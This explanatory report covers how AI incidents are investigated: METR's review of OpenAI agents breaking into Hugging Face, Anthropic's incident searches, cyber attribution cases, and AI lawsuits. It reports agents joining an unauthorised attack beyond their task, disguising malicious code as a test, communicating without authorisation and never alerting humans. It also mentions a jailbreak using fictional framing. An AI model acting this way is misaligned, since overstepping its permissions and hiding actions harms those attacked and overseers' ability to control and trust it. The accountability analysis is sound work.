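The outside reviewers never had access to the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could run the model again in a similar setting to see whether it would do the same thing.

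The reviewers also depended on AI to read the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it as a harmless test. The reviewers saw no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

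### Whether such a review is independent

Critics argue that the arrangement would not count as independent in most other industries. OpenAI defined the period, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and edited out what it considered confidential. It will also decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. In the critics' view, OpenAI got the credit for an outside investigation without much of the exposure, and some would prefer a federal investigator.

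Politicians took up part of the complaint. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, told OpenAI in a letter on 9 September that it had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. A second letter, published by Capitol Releases (2026), accused the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

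Hawley's charge and the reviewers' statement about redactions can both be true. The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to *their* conclusions without a note in the text, and their conclusions concerned a narrow set of questions. Among other things, OpenAI withheld how it trained the main model, which is an important detail for a senator.

In a footnote about their independence, the authors wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, while standing by their substantive claims. The critics are therefore right that the relationship influenced the text, but it is hard to tell how much because readers cannot compare the published version with the drafts.

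Defenders of the review mainly argue that it was better than having only OpenAI's account. OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts, made nine researchers available for questions, and twice extended the work when the reviewers found the data inadequate. The findings were unflattering, and the public learned that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, often after recognising that it was outside their task, and that none of those in the transcripts had tried to alert a human.

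The terms seem to have limited the reviewers' questions more than they distorted the answers. Within their remit, the reviewers contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive and published their disagreement on the same day as OpenAI's report. But the questions OpenAI agreed to did not cover the 27 June decision to let the tests continue, even though it fell within the dates OpenAI set. OpenAI's own account is the only source on why the staff made that decision and who knew about the May sightings.

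Invited reviewers can also testify in public. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation. METR's president did attend. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the Hugging Face case, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents, and argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. Without METR's review, the senators would have had fewer such facts from outside the companies. However, METR had no findings from its review on how OpenAI handled the early warnings.

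### What METR had asked for

METR had published its own design for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Its argument rested on the Hugging Face incident and on 44 others it had documented in May, in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

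The Decoder described two groups of questions that investigators should ask. The first is about the behaviour: which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The second is about the causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its origins.

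METR wanted the access it needed to answer these questions. A transcript can show what an agent did, but finding out whether it would do worse under other conditions requires running it under those conditions. The access in the Hugging Face review fell well short of what METR wanted.

| Access METR proposed | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
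| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

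OpenAI itself investigated the training question. It found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. It also found a rise in unauthorised communication between agents. These admissions are useful and the explanation is plausible, but no outsider tested the findings in the August review. METR had wanted outside researchers to have access to investigate these findings most of all.

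METR proposed a compromise between publishing quickly and investigating in depth. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so a narrower first investigation could give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face review is best understood as one of these first investigations. OpenAI's critics judged it as a full inquiry, which is understandable because the agreement didn't commit OpenAI to a second stage.

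### The inquiry at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In three cases, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had connected it to the open internet.

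On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out a plan for an independent review by METR, and in September the company announced that it had signed an agreement. By then, preparing for the review had already exposed a gap in the company's own search for incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had relied on an AI agent and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

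Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence for inviting reviewers, regardless of how independent they are, because a company that has to hand over a complete set of records must first check whether it has one. But Anthropic also ran the second search itself, using its own model, Claude, to do the reading. The first search missed a case because it looked in too few places. The second looked almost everywhere, so its main risk is that Claude misjudged some of what it read. Outsiders could test that by rereading a sample.

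METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much terms can vary between the same two parties. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the authors changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

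Those terms were already changing. In mid-October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company also said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment helps it meet the financial condition, but operational independence is harder for any organisation whose research requires access that only a few companies can grant.

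METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, came out of one of these closer engagements. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but concluded, contrary to the company's assessment, that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

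## The case for government findings on the model of cyber attribution

Invited reviewers see only the evidence one company holds, and METR's team could not have intercepted phone calls or questioned informants. Supporters of government findings therefore argue that when attackers hide behind false accounts and rented servers, only a state can combine the technical traces with intelligence about the people involved. They add that a government sometimes has to act before it can publish its proof and while the facts are still in dispute, as they were when the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

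Cyber attribution is the practice of working out who carried out a computer attack. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that only states can draw on a wide enough range of sources to attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty.

One of their examples is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA, universities and other bodies that came to light in 1998. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. A Defense Department unit then added intercepted communications, human sources and the history of overhead images of suspect buildings, which could show whether someone had recently installed communications equipment. With these, investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. (This account comes from interviews with former members of the task forces, who had an interest in the story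 of their own success.)

### From a trace to a culprit

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intruders got in, which servers they used and what they took. Much of the evidence at this level comes from attackers' habits. They reuse code and servers because it saves effort, and they keep working hours. When the US indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Other evidence comes from mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had once used in a post containing his real name.

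At the operational level, analysts test competing explanations against the technical findings, the political context, and estimates of what the attack required. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, would have needed testing on centrifuges of the same type. These are expensive and hard to obtain, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments.

The strategic level is about who was responsible and why. Senior officials are supposed to look for weak assumptions and ask for other explanations, and if the stakes are high enough, they may have a second team repeat the whole analysis. Certainty tends to fall at higher levels, because server logs can show how someone broke in but rarely why. Investigations also don't have to follow the levels in order, since a government may learn of an attack from an intercepted message before anyone finds a technical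 trace.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. The purpose of a finding determines which of these an investigation has to identify. Identifying the machine is enough for a company that wants to block a server, but a government that wants to punish another state has to identify the responsible party.

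Governments rarely attribute cyber attacks alone. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that states have become better at attribution, often by working with companies. Some companies can make substantial progress without any spies. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to trace a hacker's handle to a man named Chen Ping, then found his online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, though they report that other leading firms were more sceptical of research into online personas.

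They also found that the most detailed public attribution reports came from companies. The security firm Mandiant's report on one Chinese army unit was more detailed than the US indictment of that unit's officers 15 months later. So the claim that "only governments can do this" is too strong as a general rule, though it holds best for careful attackers who make few publicly visible mistakes.

The last step is deciding whether to name the culprit. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, but he had offered no evidence. The 2014 indictment was much more specific. It named victims and gave the times of thefts, though it still left out most of the forensic detail.

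Rid and Buchanan prefer the second approach. Publishing more makes the accuser more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis and helps other organisations defend themselves. The main drawback is that it can expose sources and methods. It can also prompt attackers to shut down an operation that investigators are still watching. In one espionage campaign, the attackers dismantled their operation within an hour of a company's report on it.

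### The Sony Pictures hack

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures logged in and found a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The hackers had stolen films and confidential records, and they made thousands of computers unusable. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader.

The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December, less than four weeks later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* listed three grounds:

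- The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, its encryption and the way it deleted data.
- Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
- The tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters.

The FBI said it had more evidence but could not share all of it without exposing sensitive sources and methods.

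Many security experts were unconvinced that North Korea had hacked Sony. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called the evidence circumstantial, easy to fake and even easier to misread. He noted that the hackers had made threats about the film only after the media raised the possible connection. According to TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack*, the security researcher Marc Rogers suspected a former employee because the malware contained paths and passwords from inside Sony's network. TheWrap also quoted a writer on the national security blog Lawfare, who said that any country familiar with North Korea's methods could imitate them.

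The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) reported that a security firm, Norse, had briefed law enforcement on its theory that an insider was likely involved. The FBI replied that it had no credible information pointing to anyone other than North Korea. Reason reported that, according to a source briefed on the investigation, the agency had considered an insider but the evidence did not support the theory.

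In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, released a little more information. He said the hackers normally hid behind proxy servers, which relay traffic to disguise its origin, but had sometimes failed to do so, and their messages then came from addresses that only North Koreans used (Fortune, 2015). He had urged the intelligence agencies to declassify this, according to International Business Times' *Sony hackers 'got sloppy' and posted from North Korea servers*.

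Prosecutors made the full case public in September 2018, when they unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) answers most of the sceptics' points. It drew on about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, about 85 formal requests to foreign countries, and help from Mandiant.

The complaint fits Schneier's account of the timing of the threats. In the first messages it quotes, the hackers asked for money and did not mention the film. But someone using a Facebook account in the name of "Andoson David" was researching Sony, *The Interview* and its actors from 2 September, almost three months before the attack became public. The same account was used to send malware to people connected with the film. The hackers therefore did not get the idea of targeting the film from news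 coverage of the attack.

Investigators also found a way the intruders could have got in without an insider. On 25 September a Sony employee received an email with a link to malware disguised as a video. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems made seven connections to an address written into that malware. The intruders then had about two months to learn the layout of Sony's network. An FBI agent inferred that this was how they obtained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers found in the destructive malware.

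The evidence in the complaint makes imitation by another country much less likely, though this is harder to rule out completely. Hackers had used the same devices to log in to several of the accounts involved, some of them from North Korean IP addresses. One of those addresses had been used to scan a Sony website on 22 September. The email account behind "Andoson David" also had many links to accounts that Park used in his own name while working for Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company. An impostor would have had to reproduce these links between accounts and devices as well as copy some code.

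The case against the group is stronger than the case against Park himself, because the complaint says that he may not have been the only user of his accounts. The complaint also only had to show probable cause, which is enough for an arrest warrant but well short of what a conviction requires. And the hackers had destroyed so much data that nobody could fully reconstruct what they did inside the network.

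The dates in the complaint suggest that the FBI knew more in December 2014 than it published. An agent looked at the "Andoson David" page on 8 December, eleven days before the public accusation, and a forensic team examined the employee's computer that month. The sceptics had good reason to find the published evidence weak, but any who judged the strength of the whole case by it were mistaken.

### The planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

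During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' computers. The Olympic website went down, so many visitors could not print their tickets. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that within days research teams had found features in the malware that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea.

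Talos, Cisco's threat research group, compared Olympic Destroyer with malware linked to several suspects. Like malware from Lazarus, the group behind the Sony attack, Olympic Destroyer overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. It also looked for a file whose name resembled one from a Lazarus bank theft. It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by one Chinese group, and a function for generating encryption keys with malware used by another Chinese group. It spread through networks in much the same way as NotPetya, malware that had struck Ukraine the year before.

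Most of these clues turned out to be weak. The shared password-stealing code came from a free tool that anyone could download, and other researchers had already published descriptions of the Lazarus file names and deletion method. Talos concluded that the attacker had planted false evidence and that the malware alone was not enough to identify the attacker.

The most convincing clue took longer to dismiss. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, in most of the programs they build. It lists the tools used and the number of components each contributed. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested the same people had built both on the same setup.

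Kaspersky gave two slightly different accounts of how it reacted. *The Olympic False Flag* says the company's researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered when evidence from an affected site in South Korea did not fit. Kaspersky's technical blog, Securelist, says the match with Lazarus felt too good to be true from the beginning.

The investigators tested the header against the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolkit. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. Building the same code with the 2010 tools would have produced a completely different header, so someone must have copied the Lazarus header into the file.

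The researchers then found a second copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. It lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down, and its header was genuine. According to Kaspersky, the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

The forgery failed partly because the attackers were careless. If they had built the wiper with the old toolkit, the header would have matched the code, and this test probably wouldn't have exposed the forgery. The test also took a lot of time for a single file, and analysts may not have that time when officials want a culprit named.

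Private researchers could show that someone had framed North Korea but had trouble showing who. US officials named a suspect sooner, saying anonymously before the Games ended that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had hacked several hundred Olympic computers and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reported that the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses, among other tricks.

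In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks, including the one that used the Olympic Destroyer malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleged that two of them had written parts of Olympic Destroyer. Prosecutors thanked Google, Facebook, Twitter and Cisco, including its Talos group, for their help. British officials published their own account of the GRU's targeting of the Olympic Games alongside the charges, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* (2020).

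Olympic Destroyer also casts doubt on the evidence the FBI first presented in the Sony case. The FBI had pointed to similar code, similar methods of deleting data and North Korean IP addresses, and the Olympic attackers reportedly faked all of these. Schneier's general warning about such evidence was therefore sound, even though the later charges make North Korea's responsibility for the Sony hack very likely. The most important evidence in the Sony case came from accounts and devices rather than the malware, and in the Olympics case it apparently came from intelligence.

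### What changes when the attacker uses AI

AI can give investigators evidence that was not available after the 2014 Sony hack. Prosecutors in that case had to piece together the hackers' plans from searches and messages in email and social media accounts. When an attacker uses a hosted AI model, the developer may hold the whole sequence of instructions, along with account and payment records. Rid and Buchanan observed that attack code rarely reveals a motive, but prompts often do because the user has to tell the model what to do. In the theft of Mexican government data, the recovered conversations included the hacker's cover story.

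This moves some of the advantage from governments to developers, but a log may not identify the person responsible, for instance when the customer bought access through a reseller. An attacker who runs an open model on their own machines leaves no developer log. In both cases, investigators have to return to the older methods of tracing servers and money, obtaining foreign records and using informants, and governments are better at most of these.

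AI may also make attackers' habits less useful as evidence. Reused code is a useful clue because writing new code takes effort, and AI greatly reduces that effort. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report was already using AI to rebuild its tools. Language may become a weaker clue too. The Sony hackers' threats were full of English errors that a chatbot would have corrected in seconds.

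Attackers' working hours should remain useful for attribution a little longer. Anthropic could still use them in the 2025 espionage case because people had to approve the main steps. As attackers hand more of those approvals to AI, the timing of their activity will reveal less about them.

Estimates of the resources an attack required are also becoming less reliable. Analysts reasoned that very few organisations had the means to carry out Stuxnet. This reasoning still works when an attack requires physical equipment such as centrifuges, but much less well when it requires skilled labour, because an attack that looks like the work of a government team may now come from one person with an AI subscription.

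AI could also make false clues easier to plant, although it should help analysts run the sort of consistency check that exposed the Olympic forgery. It is hard to say whether forgers or analysts will gain more. If technical clues become less reliable, intelligence about people will matter more, and the argument for government attribution will get stronger.

The case for government findings is much weaker for incidents in which no person was hiding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering it, so there was no foreign agency to spy on and no conspirator to identify. The answers were in the two companies' own records. A government could have helped by demanding documents and testimony, but its intelligence services would have added little. The case is similarly weak for many disputes between a developer and a provider over whether a safeguard failed.

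### Whether to believe a government that withholds its evidence

The obvious objection to government findings is that the public often has to take them on trust. Schneier compared the Sony accusation to the US government's claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, which also relied on secret evidence and turned out to be wrong. He cited the cyber policy researcher Allan Friedman's concern that the US can benefit diplomatically from sounding overconfident, because other states will then expect to be caught. Sony had a reason to welcome the finding too, since blaming a foreign power might help it against lawsuits, and AI developers have a similar incentive.

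A subtler problem, Rid and Buchanan write, is that analysts may find what their superiors expect. They imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Shia activists inside the country and then assume, without evidence of a link, that Iran ordered it. A US agency investigating a Chinese AI company could make a similar mistake.

Governments reply that publishing the evidence can destroy its source. If a state learns that someone has intercepted a particular conversation, it will stop using that channel, and the next attack will be harder to trace. Talos accepted this point even while complaining about poor attribution, noting that the organisations with the best evidence may be the least willing to share it.

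Supporters can also point to what happened later in these two cases.

| | Sony Pictures | Olympic Destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| First US accusation | December 2014, in a formal FBI statement | February 2018, by anonymous officials |
| Support offered at the time | Similar code, servers and tools | An unpublished intelligence report |
| Public charges | September 2018 | October 2020 |
| Delay | 3 years 9 months | 2 years 8 months |

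In both cases the charges named the same state as the original accusation. The complaint against Park also contained evidence held by email providers, social media companies and Sony, which would have been hard for the FBI to invent. For the Olympics, Kaspersky's work supports the anonymous officials' claim that someone had tried to frame North Korea, but it does not show that the culprit was Russian.

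This is a decent record, but it consists of only two cases, which are not a random sample. Prosecutors bring charges when their evidence holds up. A government has little reason to announce that an early accusation was wrong, so the public would mostly see the successes. The same government also made the accusations and brought the charges, which remain allegations unless a court convicts someone.

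The delay is a bigger problem for AI incidents than it was for Sony. A developer that loses access to a market, or a company accused of copying a model, may suffer most of the damage long before any indictment. The six Chinese companies named in the US advisory of September 2026 are in roughly that position. Charges might eventually show whether the agencies had intelligence of their own.

Governments can shorten the wait by releasing part of the evidence. Within weeks, Comey got one fact about North Korean addresses declassified that the FBI's first statement had not disclosed. When prosecutors unsealed the charges against Park, they also gave security companies details of the hackers' accounts to use in the companies' own investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The companies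 could then compare the government's evidence with records that the government did not control.

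## The case for settling disputes in court

The US government published its most detailed evidence on the Sony hack when prosecutors had to satisfy a judge. People who want courts to settle AI disputes want every party to face similar pressure. A court can order a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, make both sides' experts answer questions under oath, and bind the parties to the result. METR, which has none of these powers, had to bargain with OpenAI for transcripts, and OpenAI was free to ignore METR's conclusions.

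### How evidence about an AI system reaches a court

Suppose that the furniture wholesaler sues the software company and the developer in a US federal court over its deleted order history.

Lawyers first have to preserve the evidence. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, even if it would normally delete them, and a judge can reinforce this duty with a preservation order. If the company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

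The next stage is discovery, in which each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath before the trial. The wholesaler could ask for both companies' logs and any emails in which engineers discussed the fault. It could also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as a cloud host. Its requests have to be relevant and proportionate to what is at stake, and it can only get records that someone kept. Whether anyone kept them may depend on whether a statute required it.

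A protective order limits who can see the material. In software cases, for example, the judge may let the other side's expert read source code only on an offline computer. This answers part of the developers' argument that their logs are too sensitive to share, but it also means the public may never see the evidence.

Each side then calls its own experts. A federal judge admits an expert's opinion only if it is based on sufficient data and reliably applies reliable methods. The opposing lawyers can cross-examine the expert. If the developer's expert testified that the clerk had jailbroken the model, the wholesaler's lawyer could ask whether a misconfigured test database might also have produced the same log.

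A party that offers a log also has to authenticate it. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is. Certified computer records can be admitted without a live witness, but the certificate does not establish that their contents are reliable.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

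In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, having got ChatGPT to reproduce long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had "hacked" the product with deceptive prompts that normal users would not write. The parties were in effect arguing about a jailbreak, and reading normal users' conversations was the obvious way to find out what ChatGPT gave them.

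OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to keep all the output data it would otherwise delete. The order exempted some business customers but covered a huge number of people unconnected to the case. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order, and the duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until late September.

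The parties also fought over how many conversations the news organisations could read. OpenAI held tens of billions. The plaintiffs wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, more than two years after the lawsuit began.

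To protect users' privacy, the judges relied on a small sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. These protections are substantial, but people tell chatbots things about their lives that can identify them even after software has removed their names.

A random sample of 20 million conversations is very good for measuring how common something is. If ChatGPT reproduces an article in one conversation in a million, the sample should contain about 20 examples. But it is nearly useless for finding one particular incident. Something that happens once in 100 million conversations has about an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample. To investigate a specific misuse, a court needs the full records of the accounts involved, as in the lawsuits over deaths.

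### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company took reasonable care.

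The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and pleaded that Adam's death resulted, at least in part, from his "misuse" and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. His parents say ChatGPT itself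 had told him he could get an answer by saying the question was for a story.

The transcripts should settle that last point by showing who first suggested the fictional framing and whether the model also answered plain requests. They can also show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral to a helpline. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals and the family's count of 377 flagged messages could both be correct, but neither shows whether the model kept helping after it told him to seek help. Outsiders can't check this, because the family's complaint quotes extracts and OpenAI filed its transcripts under seal, but a jury could read the conversations in order.

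Transcripts can't show why the model answered as it did, or what OpenAI knew about the risk. In an amended complaint, the Raines alleged that before their son's death, the company had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. The evidence for or against this claim is in OpenAI's internal instructions, test results and emails.

Other lawsuits depend on what OpenAI knew. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, filed seven suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In discovery, a plaintiff can request the alert itself and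 ask which staff saw it and what they decided.

The hardest question in Raine is whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT. His family, doctors and outside experts can testify about it, but no record contains the answer. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a legal analysis, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will depend on causation, and notes that courts may not apply strict product liability at all because they have usually treated software as a service. Whether a distressed teenager's behaviour counts as unforeseeable "misuse" is also a legal judgement.

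Discovery can be hard on the people who sue. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. The company might argue that friends and relatives could testify about other causes of his distress, but some families would presumably drop a case rather than answer such requests.

The case is still far from a verdict. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it. Lawyers for the families who had requested coordination expected terabytes of data and numerous witnesses, and wanted to avoid repeating the work in every case. By August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the court had got as far as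 approving a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The coordination covers only California's state courts. One of the 12 lawsuits concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge has allowed a separate suit over the same deaths to continue (Daily Journal: *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so two courts could reach different findings about the same conversations.

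### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using shared lawyers and complaints with large passages of identical text. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

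To prove deception, the states need to compare OpenAI's public statements with what its staff knew at the time. They already rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics, but safety test results, internal warnings and reports of harm would be better evidence. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim survives, Iowa may be able to question staff about the 27 June decision to let the hacking tests continue, which was outside METR's review.

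### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Courts can also give a faulty record more authority than it deserves. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Software errors made money appear to be missing. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and required many of them to repay money they had never taken. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

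The law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

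Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had her own computer expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about the system. A jury still convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Hearing experts from both sides did not help much when only one side had access to the fault records.

The truth came out through journalism, campaigning and eventually another court. Computer Weekly published the stories of several subpostmasters in 2009. A group of 555 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, later sued the Post Office in the High Court. The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the claimants obtained it along with thousands of other fault records. Experts for both sides studied these records, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely,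 which the Post Office had long denied. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls and had done so many times.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Most of the others stood until Parliament overturned them in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous.

The presumption allowed prosecutors to rely on the computer without first proving that it worked. It was one cause, and another was that the Post Office withheld evidence it had a duty to disclose. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reform in January 2025. It wanted to deal with specialist software like Horizon without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and photograph. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

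An AI developer that accuses a user of misuse could have a similar advantage. The accusation may rest on the developer's logs and classifiers, while the user has at most a copy of the conversation.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

US judges are considering a rule that would require a party offering an AI system's conclusion to show that it is reliable. Under the existing rules, an expert who relies on an AI system has to satisfy the reliability test for expert testimony. It is less clear what happens if a party offers the system's output directly, or through an employee who ran the system but can't explain how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert test to that output if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

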